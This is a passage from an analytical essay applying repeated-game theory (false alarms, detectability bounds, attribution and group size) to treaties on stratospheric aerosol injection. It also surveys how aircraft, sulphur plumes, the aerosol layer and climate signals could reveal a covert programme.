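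This advice depends heavily on knowing how often extreme errors occur. If errors are normally distributed and every state complies, a reading at least 2.34 standard deviations too high occurs about once a century. If large natural disturbances are more frequent than that, a very high reading might be better evidence of a volcanic eruption than of a breach, and the states would end their agreement permanently because of it. They could reduce this risk by subtracting known natural sources before applying the threshold. But if they doubted their estimate of the remaining errors, a temporary suspension would be more cautious, even though it does worse in the model.

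### Reducing the temptation in advance

The loss qb/(p − q) is proportional to b, so reducing the gain from cheating also reduces the loss from false alarms. Green technology can do this, because a country with plenty of renewable energy gains less from secretly burning extra fossil fuel. Harstad and his co-authors therefore find that the best agreement requires countries to invest more in green technology than they would if everyone could commit to low emissions.

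If countries could observe every breach, only impatient countries (those with a low δ) would need to overinvest. With false alarms, even very patient countries should overinvest. At the level of investment that would otherwise be ideal, the benefit of the last unit just matches its cost, so investing slightly more has almost no net cost. But that increase directly reduces b, and with it the loss from false alarms.

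How the countries use the reduction depends on whether they can adjust the threshold. Suppose investment halves b from 2 to 1 and leaves L at 3. If the threshold is fixed, with p at 0.3 and q at 0.1, the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 per period, and the suspension needed at δ = 0.9 falls from eight years to three. If the countries can choose the threshold, they should keep the permanent punishment and raise the threshold from 2.34 to about 2.74 standard deviations. False alarms then occur about once in 320 years instead of once in 104.

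The approach assumes that others can see the investment, which is plausible for wind farms and power stations even where emissions are hard to measure. It would also suit some SAI agreements. A member that has already paid for its aircraft, bases and sulphur saves less by flying with its tanks partly empty, so a joint programme could ask for these payments in advance. Under a restraint agreement, however, a state that builds a large stratospheric fleet makes a later breach cheaper.

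Harstad finds that countries should invest less in adapting to climate change than would otherwise be ideal, because a country that suffers less from warming has less reason to keep its emissions down. In an agreement to limit SAI, adaptation could have the opposite effect. A hot country with better irrigation and heat-resistant crops would gain less from secretly adding to the cooling (a smaller b).

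### A limit for every punishment scheme

The thresholds above apply when all parties suffer together after an alarm. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that applies much more widely. It covers every Nash equilibrium of a discounted repeated game in which no signal can rule out compliance or a breach. The players may see the same signals or different ones, and the limit would hold even if a neutral mediator collected all the evidence and advised each player privately. In words, weak evidence can support strong incentives only if players are very patient or their payoffs vary a great deal. The formula is

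gain from breaching ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

The gain on the left is an average over the whole game, with later periods discounted. Detectability measures how much a breach changes the probabilities of the different signals. For an alarm that either sounds or does not, it equals (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)]. The variance appears because a player has an incentive to comply only if its future payoff is different after a good signal than after a bad one.

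With q = 0.1, detectability is 2.8 at p = 0.6, 0.44 at p = 0.3 and only 0.0044 at p = 0.12. Detectability depends on the square of the gap between p and q, so halving the gap cuts detectability to a quarter. To compensate, states would have to discount the future about a quarter as heavily.

To see how restrictive the limit can be, suppose that each of the two states has its own alarm with p = 0.12 and q = 0.1, that δ = 0.9, and that a state complies in a share a of all periods. Its average gain from breaching whenever it should comply is 2a, and the detectability of doing so is 0.0044a. Payoffs between −2 and 5 cannot have a variance above 12.25. The limit therefore requires

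(2a)² ≤ 9 × 0.0044a × 12.25,

so a can be at most about 0.12. Whatever punishments the states devise within this game, neither will comply in more than about one period in eight.

Sugaya and Wolitzky analyze a similar game in which both players observe a separate signal of each player's action, and each signal is correct with a given probability. At δ = 0.9, by their formula, both players can cooperate at the same time in at most 99% of periods if the signals are right 90% of the time, and in at most 73% if the signals are right 60% of the time. If the signals are right only 52% of the time, the players can never cooperate at the same time.

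They also prove a partial converse. Suppose all players see the same signals, the signals give separate evidence about each player, and no signal is extremely rare. Then almost any outcome that everyone prefers to a breakdown is possible if detectability is high enough relative to 1 − δ. This is consistent with the earlier finding that no amount of patience is enough when p = 0.12 and q = 0.1, because the punishment there is a suspension, which hurts everyone and benefits nobody. If the alarm identifies a state, that state can compensate the other, and a false alarm then only moves money between them.

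With such payments, the threshold becomes b/[b + (p − q)L], or 0.97 for p = 0.12. A state at that threshold would have to pay about 103 after an alarm, or 34 years of the benefits of cooperation, knowing that it had probably done nothing wrong. Better monitoring makes the payments more realistic. At p = 0.6, a state with δ = 0.9 would owe about 4.4, or a year and a half of benefits.

### Pooling evidence over several periods

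States can also wait and judge several years of evidence together. According to the abstract of *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991), faster reporting makes cooperation harder when monitoring is imperfect and the interest rate is already low, although under perfect monitoring it helps cooperation in the same way as a lower interest rate.

A two-year review shows how this can happen. Suppose p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.95. If the states respond to each year's alarm, they suspend cooperation for two years at a time, and false alarms lower their payoffs by about 0.4 a year. Suppose instead that an inspectorate keeps its results secret for two years and the states respond only if both years produced an alarm. The chance of this is 1% (0.1 × 0.1) when everyone complies and 6% (0.6 × 0.1) when there is a breach in one of the years.

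That increase of five percentage points is much smaller than the yearly system's fifty, so the penalty has to be much larger. A suspension of about 31 years is enough. The expected loss from false alarms, valued at the start of each review period, is again 0.4, but the states now bear it every two years instead of every year, so their average loss falls to about 0.2.

Monitoring results must stay secret until the review ends. If the states learned after the first year that there had been no alarm, they would know that no penalty could follow, and both would breach in the second year. The method also cannot be extended far. Even at δ = 0.95, a three-year review that required three alarms would need a penalty worth more than the whole agreement. Pooling evidence therefore suits patient states with fairly good monitoring. It is still subject to Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit, which already allows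 for any use of past signals.

*Test-then-Punish* considers two statistical rules that need less secrecy. In the first, the players update a running score for each participant after every round. The score rises when the participant's behaviour fits a breach better than compliance, and falls when it fits compliance better. Punishment begins if the score ever passes a fixed limit. The players can set the limit so that the chance of ever punishing someone who complied stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, even over infinitely many rounds.

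A simplified version for the two-state game assumes that p and q are known. The score starts at 1. An alarm multiplies it by p/q, and a year without one multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The states punish when the score reaches 20, which keeps the lifetime chance of a false punishment below 5% for each score. With q = 0.1, the score under a continuous breach takes about five years to reach 20 if p = 0.6, a little over twenty years if p = 0.3, and more than 1,400 years if p = 0.12.

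If the parties keep one score for the agreement as a whole, false alarms can then cost them at most 5% of its value, equivalent to 0.15 a year when L = 3. Responding to each alarm would cost 0.4 or 1.0. In exchange, the states need enough patience to be deterred by a late response. By the fixed-lag condition from the previous section, a five-year delay requires a δ of about 0.83 and a delay of twenty-two years requires about 0.96. (These are approximate, since the actual delay would vary.)

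A state could exploit the running score by complying for years before it cheats. Compliance lowers the score, so a state with a good record can breach for longer before its score reaches the limit. With p = 0.6, ten years of compliance would typically extend the time to detection from about five years to about thirteen. *Test-then-Punish* therefore guarantees detection only for players who deviate in the same way in every round, and shows only that no such player gains much by deviating from the start.

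Its other rule divides the game into blocks of equal length. At the end of each block, the players compare what each participant did with what it had promised, and they punish permanently if the difference is too large. Each comparison covers only that block, so nobody can carry credit into the next one. The rule works against any pattern of cheating, and with high probability players still have little to gain from deviating as the game goes on. But every block brings a new risk of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of blocks.

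Longer blocks make false alarms much rarer, but they let cheating continue longer before anyone responds. For two players with two possible actions each, and a tolerance of 0.2 for the difference between observed and promised behaviour, the paper's formula guarantees a false-alarm chance below 5% per block only when a block has at least 254 rounds, or about 21 years if each round lasts a month. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so shorter blocks might be enough in practice.

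Both rules assume that players see each other's actions exactly, which would not hold for SAI. In *Test-then-Punish*, doubt arises only because the agreed plan tells players to randomise. States monitoring aerosol releases would instead have noisy measurements. Errors that persist from one year to the next would be especially harmful, because pooling works by averaging out independent errors. An instrument that always reads 10% too high would make a compliant state look more guilty every year.

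## When a breach is detected but nobody knows who committed it

States can be sure that someone has breached an agreement without knowing who. Stratospheric winds mix aerosols from different sources, so any member could be responsible for a haze thicker than agreed. Attribution (establishing which party committed the breach) makes a guilty state easier to punish and determines whether innocent states have to suffer the punishment too.

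### Three countries and one alarm

A third country, C, can join the earlier game without changing b or L. Each contribution now takes 4.5 from the contributor and gives 2.5 to every country, including the contributor. Each country gets 3 if all three comply and 0 if none does. A country that breaches alone gets 5 and leaves the others with 0.5 each.

Let δ = 0.9, and let a single alarm sound with probability 0.6 if one country breaches and 0.1 if all comply. By the earlier formula b/[δ(p − q)], A must lose at least 4.44 after an alarm to be deterred. B and C must lose at least as much, because either of them might have been the one tempted. The three countries must therefore lose at least 13.3 in total after each alarm, and none of them can receive what the others lose. If A paid B after every alarm, B would have less to fear from an alarm and more reason to breach. A fine paid to an outside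 fund would deter all three, but they would still lose the money. With this collective punishment, false alarms reduce each country's payoff by 0.4 per period, from 3 to 2.6.

Each country could instead have its own alarm, with the same probabilities, that responds only to what that country does. A country whose alarm sounds pays 4.44, which the other two split. A country that complies pays an average of 0.44 per period because of false alarms and receives the same amount from the other countries' false alarms, so it keeps its full 3 on average. A breach raises the expected payment by 0.5 × 4.44 = 2.22, worth 2 today, which cancels the gain from the breach. If a country refuses to pay, the others end the agreement, which is worth 30 to that country.

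*Lectures 5–6* (Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a two-player game with the same contrast and adds that very patient players do not need money, because one can work while the other rests. Members of a joint SAI programme could similarly make a suspect fly extra missions for the others.

Compensation can deter a breach even if the alarm sometimes names the wrong country. Suppose that a single alarm sounds with the same probabilities as before but always names one country, and that after a breach it names the guilty one with probability r. If r = 1, a payment of 3.7 deters a breach. If r = 2/3, the payment has to be 7.4, because a country that breaches will sometimes collect compensation from an innocent one. At δ = 0.9, no country would pay more than the 30 that the agreement is worth to it, and a payment of 30 deters a breach as long as r is at least 0.42. A random guess would be right a third of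 the time, so even quite poor attribution can avoid collective punishment. But compensation also gives B and C a reason to want A accused, and perhaps to fabricate evidence.

### What the evidence has to distinguish

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin worked out in 1994 what public signals must reveal for this approach to work in general. Their result is a folk theorem, the name game theorists give to a proof that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could hold it to. It relies on two conditions:

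- **Individual full rank.** Each action a player might take produces its own pattern of signals, which the player could not reproduce by randomising among its other actions.
- **Pairwise full rank.** For any two players, a deviation by one also produces a different pattern of signals from a deviation by the other.

To state them formally, let Pᵢ be a matrix with one row for each of player i's actions and one column for each possible public signal. Each entry is the probability of that signal when i takes that action and the others follow the plan. If player i has |Aᵢ| actions, individual full rank requires

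rank(Pᵢ) = |Aᵢ|.

For pairwise full rank, stack the matrices of players i and j. The condition is

rank(Pᵢ stacked on Pⱼ) = |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1.

The 1 comes off because both matrices describe the same situation when neither player deviates.

The full theorem, as stated in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016), assumes a finite number of actions and a set of feasible payoffs with as many dimensions as there are players. Pairwise full rank must hold for every pair of players at the combinations of actions that give the extreme payoffs. Individual full rank must hold when the other players hold one player to its lowest payoff, and some feasible payoffs must give every player more than its lowest. Then, for any payoffs strictly inside the feasible set that give each player more than its lowest payoff, an equilibrium achieves them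 if δ is close enough to 1.

The next table applies the pairwise condition to countries A and B, assuming that C complies and ignoring C's alarm.

| Conduct | Single alarm: silent, sounds | Separate alarms: neither, A's only, B's only, both |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 |
| A breaches | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.36, 0.54, 0.04, 0.06 |
| B breaches | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.36, 0.04, 0.54, 0.06 |

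When A and B each have two actions, the required rank is 3. Separate alarms give a rank of 3, but a single alarm gives only 2 because a breach by A looks exactly like a breach by B.

A more precise instrument would not necessarily identify the violator. The blog post *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010) reports that a suitable combination of actions exists in "generic" games if there are at least as many possible public outcomes as any two players have actions between them. "Generic" excludes games with exact coincidences, such as equal sulphate releases by states A and B thickening the layer equally. In that case, even a perfect measurement of the total could not show which state was responsible. States would need evidence that differs by source, such as flight records or traceable particles.

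The theorem also doesn't specify how patient the states must be. Wolitzky points out that a signal that barely satisfies the rank condition requires very large swings in future payoffs, and therefore a δ very close to 1. Greater patience can make up for weak attribution, but no amount of it can make up for having no attribution at all.

### When punishing everyone deters nobody

Collective punishment was wasteful in the three-country game, but it worked because a breach made the alarm more likely. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes a market where it fails completely. Members of a cartel agree on a high price but negotiate with each customer in private, so they can't see what the others charge, only how much each firm sells. Customers buy a fixed total amount, and a firm that secretly cuts its price tends to take sales from the others.

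Two firms might agree to start a price war whenever either of them wins more than 70% of the market. If there are ten customers, each equally likely to choose either firm at equal prices, this happens by chance 10.9% of the time. Suppose firm 1 cuts its price slightly, so that each customer's chance of choosing it rises from 50% to 51%. Firm 1's chance of exceeding 70% rises from 5.5% to 6.2%, but firm 2's falls from 5.5% to 4.8%, so the total chance of a price war barely changes. For very small cuts the two changes offset each other exactly, so the threat of a price war does not discourage them at all.

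Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that when the cheater is unknown, punishing all firms equally cannot keep prices above the competitive level, whatever the discount factor. The proof assumes that the firms are alike, that sales respond smoothly to prices, and that a small equal change in everyone's price leaves the pattern of sales unchanged. If even the smallest price cut won every customer, equal punishment could work, because with many customers, one firm making all the sales would be strong evidence of cheating.

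The remedy is to treat the firms differently. Each pays a fee z for every unit it sells, and the other firms share the money. With n firms, a firm that sells one more unit pays z and forgoes z/(n − 1) in fees from the others, so its cost per unit effectively rises by nz/(n − 1), which makes undercutting less attractive. Firms that sell their exact share pay and receive the same amount, and the cartel as a whole loses nothing. If the firms are patient enough to keep paying, the fees sustain high prices.

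Real cartels did something similar. In the citric acid cartel of 1991–1995, the firms hired an international accounting firm to audit sales reports, and firms that had sold too much compensated the others. The vitamins and graphite electrodes cartels also used side payments. A firm that had sold too much could buy at an inflated price from one that had sold too little.

A secret SAI release differs from a secret price cut because it adds to the total instead of taking from someone else's share. Collective punishment would therefore deter SAI to some extent. The payment scheme applies more directly to a joint programme that can measure each member's releases. Members above their quotas would compensate the rest under a restraint agreement, and members below their quotas would do so under a provision agreement.

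### Hiding behind a more obvious suspect

Governments deciding whether to retaliate will also consider who likely committed the breach. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who faces several possible attackers and wants to punish only the guilty one. The defender can make three mistakes: a false alarm, a failure to detect an attack, and misidentification, or blaming the wrong attacker. The model is mainly about cyberattacks, but Baliga and his colleagues note that pollution can also be easier to measure than to trace to its source.

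Suppose a breach is detected and the physical evidence fits A and B equally well. If other states think A and B each breach in 10% of years, each is 50% likely to be responsible. If A's rate rises to 30%, the probability that B is responsible falls to 25%. Retaliation against B becomes less likely, so B has more reason to breach too. Baliga and colleagues show that one aggressive state can make every other state more aggressive in this way, which is a reason not to plan deterrence against one rival at a time.

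They also find that better attribution sometimes weakens deterrence. For example, states might impose sanctions only when they are more than 50% sure who is responsible, and the evidence against state A might usually leave them 60% sure, so they always act. A further investigation makes them 90% sure in half of these cases and only 30% sure in the rest, where they now do nothing. This protects A when it is innocent, but a guilty A now escapes a quarter of the time. Detecting more breaches can also weaken deterrence if the additional ones are hard to attribute, perhaps because they make similar evidence less convincing in other cases. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does failing to detect a breach that would otherwise have been blamed on the wrong state.

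A state might also deliberately make its breach look like another state's. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, states are most likely to imitate attackers that are aggressive or whose attacks are easiest to detect and attribute. A state with a large, well-known aerosol programme would fit that description.

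Deterrence improves if the defender can commit to a response in advance. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, the best commitment may be to retaliate less.

### How the number of parties matters

An SAI agreement might have three parties or nearly two hundred. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies how group size interacts with patience and information. In the model, each player's action produces an individual outcome with some random error, the errors are independent across players, and the public signal depends on these outcomes.

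If countries never breach by accident, a signal that shows only whether anyone breached can support cooperation in a group of any size, because a deliberate breach is certain to change it. Accidental breaches make group size matter, because a deliberate breach then changes the signal only in years when all the other countries comply. If each country accidentally breaches in 2% of years, the chance of such a year is 83% in a group of ten and 37% in a group of fifty.

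To measure how much the signal reveals, Sugaya and Wolitzky use channel capacity, a concept from information theory. It is

C = max I(X; Y),

where X is the list of individual outcomes and Y is the public signal. I(X; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y, and the maximum is over all the ways the players could behave. Dividing by the number of players N gives capacity per head. They prove that in every Nash equilibrium

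average gain from breaching ≤ κ√[δ/(1 − δ) × C/N],

where κ depends on the size of the errors and the range of payoffs. In a fully cooperative agreement each player could gain b by breaching, so the right-hand side must be at least b. If C/N is much smaller than 1 − δ, that is impossible, and the players behave almost as they would in a single round. As in the 2023 result by Sugaya and Wolitzky, the limit applies whether the players see the same signals or different ones.

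The consequence for monitoring depends on how C changes as the group grows. C stays roughly fixed for a single aggregate such as a market price, and presumably for the thickness of the aerosol layer. Doubling the membership then requires states to discount the future about half as heavily. If observers monitor each member separately, C grows with N, and a larger group does not make compliance harder to sustain.

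Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near converse using random audits, which publicly reveal each player's outcome with a fixed probability. Cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C grows without limit, and possible under such audits when (1 − δ)N log(N)/C shrinks to zero. The two expressions differ by a factor of log(N), which is about 3.9 for fifty players. Both conditions describe limits, so neither gives an exact threshold for a particular treaty.

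A simpler calculation can. Let inspectors audit one of n countries at random each year, always find a breach if there is one and never accuse an innocent country. Then p = 1/n, and the basic threshold b/(b + pL) becomes

δ ≥ nb/(nb + L).

With b = 2 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.87 for ten countries and 0.97 for fifty. Five audits a year among fifty countries would lower it to 0.87.

The number of states that need monitoring may be much smaller than the membership. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of one seller and many buyers, only the seller is tempted to cheat, so monitoring the seller is enough however many buyers there are. Horton and colleagues counted ten states with the aerospace industry needed for a demanding SAI programme, so inspectors enforcing a restraint agreement could concentrate on about ten states, plus any others capable of a smaller programme. A provision agreement is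 harder to monitor in this respect because every contributor has a reason to fall short.

Larger groups make cooperation far harder to sustain when states punish everyone alike. Sugaya and Wolitzky examine "co-linear" equilibria, in which the players' future payoffs always move in fixed proportion, as they do when an alarm suspends cooperation for everybody. Cooperation then fails unless 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with the number of players, even if everyone sees every individual outcome perfectly. The best collective scheme punishes everyone when the number of bad outcomes reaches a limit. In a large group, a low limit leads to frequent punishment by chance, and a high limit makes it very unlikely that any one breach will change whether punishment occurs.

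The next table shows the effect with the numbers used earlier. Each country has its own alarm with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, and b = 2 and L = 3 for every group size. Under collective punishment, cooperation ends permanently if the number of alarms in a year reaches the limit that works best for that group size. Under targeted punishment, a country whose alarm sounds compensates the others.

| Countries | Alarms that end cooperation | Lowest δ, collective punishment | Lowest δ, targeted punishment |
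|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 11 | 0.9992 | 0.57 |

Fifty countries that relied on collective punishment would have to discount the future by less than 0.1% a year, which no government does. Large groups that cooperate tend to punish offenders individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the federation that controls maple syrup production in Quebec. It monitors the sales of more than 7,000 producers, and a producer who breaks the rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of the farm.

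### When each state has its own evidence

So far we have assumed that every state sees the same alarms. In reality, each might rely on its own satellites, aircraft and informants and keep the results secret, which game theorists call private monitoring. If A breaches and B and C each independently detect it with probability p = 0.6, they will disagree about whether a breach occurred 48% of the time. If each has a false alarm probability of q = 0.1, they will also disagree 18% of the time when A has complied. A state that begins a punishment on its own evidence may look to the others like the one breaking the agreement.

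Suppose every state expects A to comply, but B gets a reading that suggests a breach. If errors are independent, B learns nothing from the reading about what C saw or will do next. B also has good reason to think the reading is wrong, since in equilibrium A does comply. Punishing A would leave B worse off and nobody would join in, so B ignores the reading. A can foresee this and breach. A public alarm avoids this problem because each state expects the others to respond to it.

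Parties can turn private evidence into a shared record by reporting it to each other. Naghizadeh and Liu consider firms that have agreed to tell each other about security breaches but are tempted to conceal their own. Each firm forms an imperfect private belief about whether the others are being honest. If the firms can report these beliefs on a common platform and are patient enough, they can again sustain cooperation. This follows from a folk theorem that Kandori and Matsushima proved in 1998.

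The reports have to be truthful, but countries have a reason to lie if they collect compensation for accusing others. With three countries, one solution is to send the money to the country that is neither accuser nor accused. If B reports A, then A pays C 2.22, and if C reports A, then A pays B the same amount. B's report never affects B's own payoff, so B has no reason to lie. A faces the same expected penalty as before, and full cooperation is still possible. However, B has no reason to tell the truth either. A small drawback to reporting, such as revealing how good its satellites are, could be enough to keep B silent, and so might an alliance with A. With only two countries, there is no third party to receive the money.

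Theorists have found ways to sustain cooperation under private monitoring without communication, but *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows that these can be fragile. The paper requires strategies to remain optimal for every discount factor above some level, so that players need not know exactly how patient the others are. This requirement is reasonable for treaties, since a government's patience can change with an election. The game used here has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, if private signals have independent errors and every signal is always possible, the requirement rules out all cooperation and both players breach in every period.

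A player will act on its private signal only if it is exactly indifferent between punishing and cooperating. Future payoffs must be set for a particular discount factor δ to create that indifference, and a slightly different δ removes it. In the payment scheme, however, B is indifferent about reporting A at any δ, because B's report does not affect its own payoff.

Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge that independent errors are a special case. Two states whose satellites passed over the same plume would probably have related evidence, so B could partly infer from its own reading what C had seen. Their theorem also does not cover players who can talk to each other. Their findings for public monitoring are more encouraging. A wide range of cooperative outcomes remains possible, even when nobody knows the exact discount factor, if the signals give separate evidence about each player and can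 distinguish that player's possible actions, and if the players can use a public lottery.

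## What can be observed of a hidden aerosol programme

All the values of p, q and k so far are invented. The real values depend on what others can observe of a programme. A state that began SAI in secret would first need aircraft and supplies. Its flights would leave plumes of sulphur dioxide, the gas would turn into a thin layer of droplets around the globe, and after some years the climate would respond. The early signals are more useful than the late ones for identifying the state responsible.

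Some studies count tonnes of sulphur and others count tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it. All sulphur releases here are in tonnes of sulphur dioxide.

### Aircraft and supplies

Lifting a million tonnes a year would take 267 planes of Iris Aero's design, or 100 if each aircraft can carry about 10,000 tonnes a year, as Yahav and colleagues assume. On those figures, a programme of 100,000 tonnes a year needs 10 to 27 aircraft, and a programme of 10,000 tonnes needs one to three. By the rule of thumb of 0.1°C per million tonnes, the 100,000-tonne programme would cool the planet by about 0.01°C.

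Smith and colleagues propose two methods for finding a covert programme, one of which is sighting the fleet. They consider only what civilians in an uninvolved state could do, so a government with spy satellites and informants should do at least as well. Airliners broadcast their positions, and satellites pick up the broadcasts worldwide. Yahav and colleagues point out that crews can switch the transmitters off, as some ships do to evade sanctions, although that does not hide an aircraft from radar or cameras.

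Observers can see an aircraft without knowing what it carries. A new type of plane that flies at 20 kilometres would attract attention anywhere, but a few converted passenger jets, which can reach the stratosphere near the poles, would be harder to tell from freighters or tankers.

Purchases of sulphur would be hard to notice, because a programme using a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would need only half a million tonnes of sulphur, less than 1% of annual world production. Deliveries would be easier to notice, because the airbases would have to take in about 2,700 tonnes of material every day. Engineered particles would be easier to trace than sulphur. Yahav and colleagues put their cost at around $5 a kilogram, or $25 billion a year for 5 million tonnes, and factories making that much would have no other obvious customer.

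Evidence of this kind can appear before the first release. SRM360 and CFG disagree about whether a polar programme would take a decade or a few years to prepare, but either would give other states time to notice. They could then respond before the state preparing the programme had gained anything, which is earlier than even the benchmark game allows. Because a base stands on some state's territory, this evidence also usually identifies the source.

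### Fresh sulphur plumes

Satellites already map sulphur dioxide from volcanoes, smelters and power stations. The second method that Smith and colleagues propose would use the same instruments to look for plumes behind the aircraft. Scientists have already traced pollution to unreported sources on the ground by combining satellite measurements with wind data, according to NASA. Those sources were stationary, whereas a plume from an aircraft would lead back to a flight path, perhaps over open ocean, and investigators would still have to connect the path with a base.

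Satellite detection of sulphur dioxide has become more sensitive. A new way of processing data from TROPOMI, a European satellite instrument, detects volcanic plumes with as little as 2 Dobson units of the gas, a measure of the amount in a column of air. Over one of the instrument's pixels, about 5.5 by 3.5 kilometres, that is roughly one tonne. The limit applies to gas that is still concentrated. Winds dilute the gas, and within weeks to months it turns into droplets.

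A programme that flies all year keeps making new plumes. If satellites had only a 1% chance of noticing it on any given day, and the days were independent, they would have a 97% chance of noticing it at least once in a year. An experiment that flies once gives them a single chance. This helps explain why Smith and colleagues think a state could hide small experiments but not a programme with cross-border effects. Their abstract gives no tonnage for the threshold between the two.

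Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, come to a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, that existing satellites cannot rapidly detect early, weak deployments. They have much smaller releases in mind, of a few tonnes to some tens of tonnes each, so the two papers are compatible. They go through the instruments now in orbit:

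- Instruments that watch the sun rise or set through the atmosphere are accurate but cover little of the globe each day.
- Those that measure sunlight scattered at the edge of the atmosphere cover more but have noisier readings.
- Space-based lasers can find faint layers but cannot tell sulphate from smoke or dust.
- Infrared instruments that look straight down can identify sulphate but give little or no information about its height.

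Sellitto and colleagues then test a proposed satellite, CAIRT, which would measure infrared radiation from the edge of the atmosphere and could detect both the gas and the droplets. They calculated what CAIRT would have measured during a simulated SAI programme that had released less than 200 tonnes by the end of its second month. Along one stretch of orbit, it would have measured 3.1 and 0.4 tonnes in two patches of gas that contained 3.4 and 0.5 tonnes in the simulation. They conclude that CAIRT would find such releases within hours to a few days. The sensitivity result is more convincing than the timing, because they used monthly averages and so did not simulate the first hours of a plume. The European Space Agency has decided not to build CAIRT.

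### The spread aerosol layer

According to Yahav and colleagues, winds carry particles around the globe within weeks to a few months, and about 1,000 kilometres north or south in a month. Once the particles have spread, other states can measure the layer from almost anywhere, but they can no longer tell from its position where it came from.

SAGE III, on the International Space Station, is the instrument best suited to measuring the haze. It records how much sunlight the atmosphere blocks at about 15 sunrises and 15 sunsets a day. Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, simulated releases of 2 and 4 million tonnes a year at the equator and calculated what an instrument of this type would record. They allowed for errors in temperature, pressure, ozone and pointing. They counted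 the haze as detectable only if it also lay more than two standard deviations from the natural level, which they took from satellite data for 2002–2004.

Once the layer had stopped growing, after about two years, both releases were detectable at every latitude and in both months examined. In the first month, the smaller release, 2 million tonnes a year, was indistinguishable from natural variation. The months in between were not tested, so the results put the detection lag for that release somewhere between one month and two years.

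Two million tonnes a year would cool the planet by 0.13 to 0.25°C, according to the conversion used by Lange and colleagues, who call these amounts small. That is about as much cooling as the five states in the earlier example agreed to in total. Lange and colleagues' result therefore does not support the claim that others would notice a programme well before it mattered. That claim depends on detecting the aircraft and the plumes.

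Work on solid particles has the same gap. Lange, Dykema and colleagues found in *Detectability of solid particle injections into the stratosphere* (2026) that the same kind of instrument could detect the release of 5 million tonnes of alumina or calcite a year. A referee objected that they had tested only one release rate and should have looked for the smallest detectable one.

Measuring the sunlight that the Earth reflects back to space is a less sensitive method. Yahav and colleagues estimate that it cannot detect a change smaller than about 0.7 watts per square metre. By their figures, producing a change of that size takes nearly 5 million tonnes of engineered particles.

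Excess releases within a joint programme are harder to detect than a new programme of the same size. If five members may each release a million tonnes a year and one releases 1.2 million, the total rises by 4%. That is less than the measurement error of instruments like SAGE III, which Yahav and colleagues put at about 5%. Averaging many readings would reduce only the random part of that error.

### The response of the climate

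Temperature is the slowest signal, because it varies from year to year for other reasons. Researchers used five climate models to simulate a release of 5 million tonnes a year, which would cause about 0.5°C of cooling by the rule of thumb. They treated one model's output as the real temperature record and used another model to search it for the effect. In 64% of the 44 comparisons, the standard method for attributing climate change needed at least 25 years of global temperatures to detect the effect.

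Much of that delay comes from the statistics. When the researchers replaced each year's temperature with an estimate based on the trend of the previous 14 years, they could detect the effect within ten years in 66% of comparisons. Using a different null hypothesis, in which the climate was already warming steadily, raised this to 80%. However, the researchers knew the year the release began and its size. States looking for a secret programme would know neither, so ten years is probably optimistic for a release of this size, and a smaller one would take longer to detect.

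Regional patterns contain more information than the global average. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, simulated five programmes that held the planet at the same temperature but released the material at different latitudes. They trained a statistical classifier to tell the programmes apart from yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. It became reliable 8 to 14 years after the start, depending on the data used. Its best yearly accuracy was 87%, compared with 20% for guessing. It never succeeded with global temperature alone, as expected, since the programmes were designed to produce the same temperature.

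Uncoordinated releases are easier to tell apart. Petchetti and Visioni cite earlier work that distinguished seven single-latitude programmes within about two years. But aircraft from several countries could reach the same latitude, so finding the latitude of a release would not necessarily identify the state responsible. Petchetti and Visioni trained and tested their classifier on a single climate model, with three simulations of each programme. The real climate will differ from any model, so their figures are probably a best case.

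People might notice a change in the sky before a change in the weather. Lemon, Keith and Albers (2024) note that this depends strongly on the amount of SAI and on how hazy the air near the ground already is. Observers could not tell from a whiter sky alone where the particles came from.

### Volcanoes, wildfires and false alarms

Volcanic eruptions put similar material in the stratosphere. Sellitto and colleagues estimate that the recent eruption of Hunga, in Tonga, released about a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and that the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, released 15 to 20 million. Smoke from large forest fires also reaches the stratosphere.

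A large eruption is unlikely to pass for a secret programme, because it releases everything at once from a known place. A programme of a million tonnes a year would take a year to match Hunga. The greater danger is that an eruption hides a programme already under way by raising the background for a year or two. The haze can also block measurements entirely at lower altitudes. Lange and colleagues note that after Pinatubo, the predecessor of SAGE III could measure only above about 24 kilometres. Eruptions therefore lower p and lengthen k, and these effects probably do more harm than the increase in q.

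Smaller events are more likely to cause false alarms. An image-recognition program found 53,993 sulphur dioxide plumes in TROPOMI's data for 2019 to 2024, or about 25 a day. Volcanoes and industry explain the great majority, but somebody still has to rule them out as covert injections. A plume near the ground is easier to dismiss than one at 20 kilometres, and a plume that reappears over the same stretch of ocean with no volcano beneath it would be hard to explain innocently.

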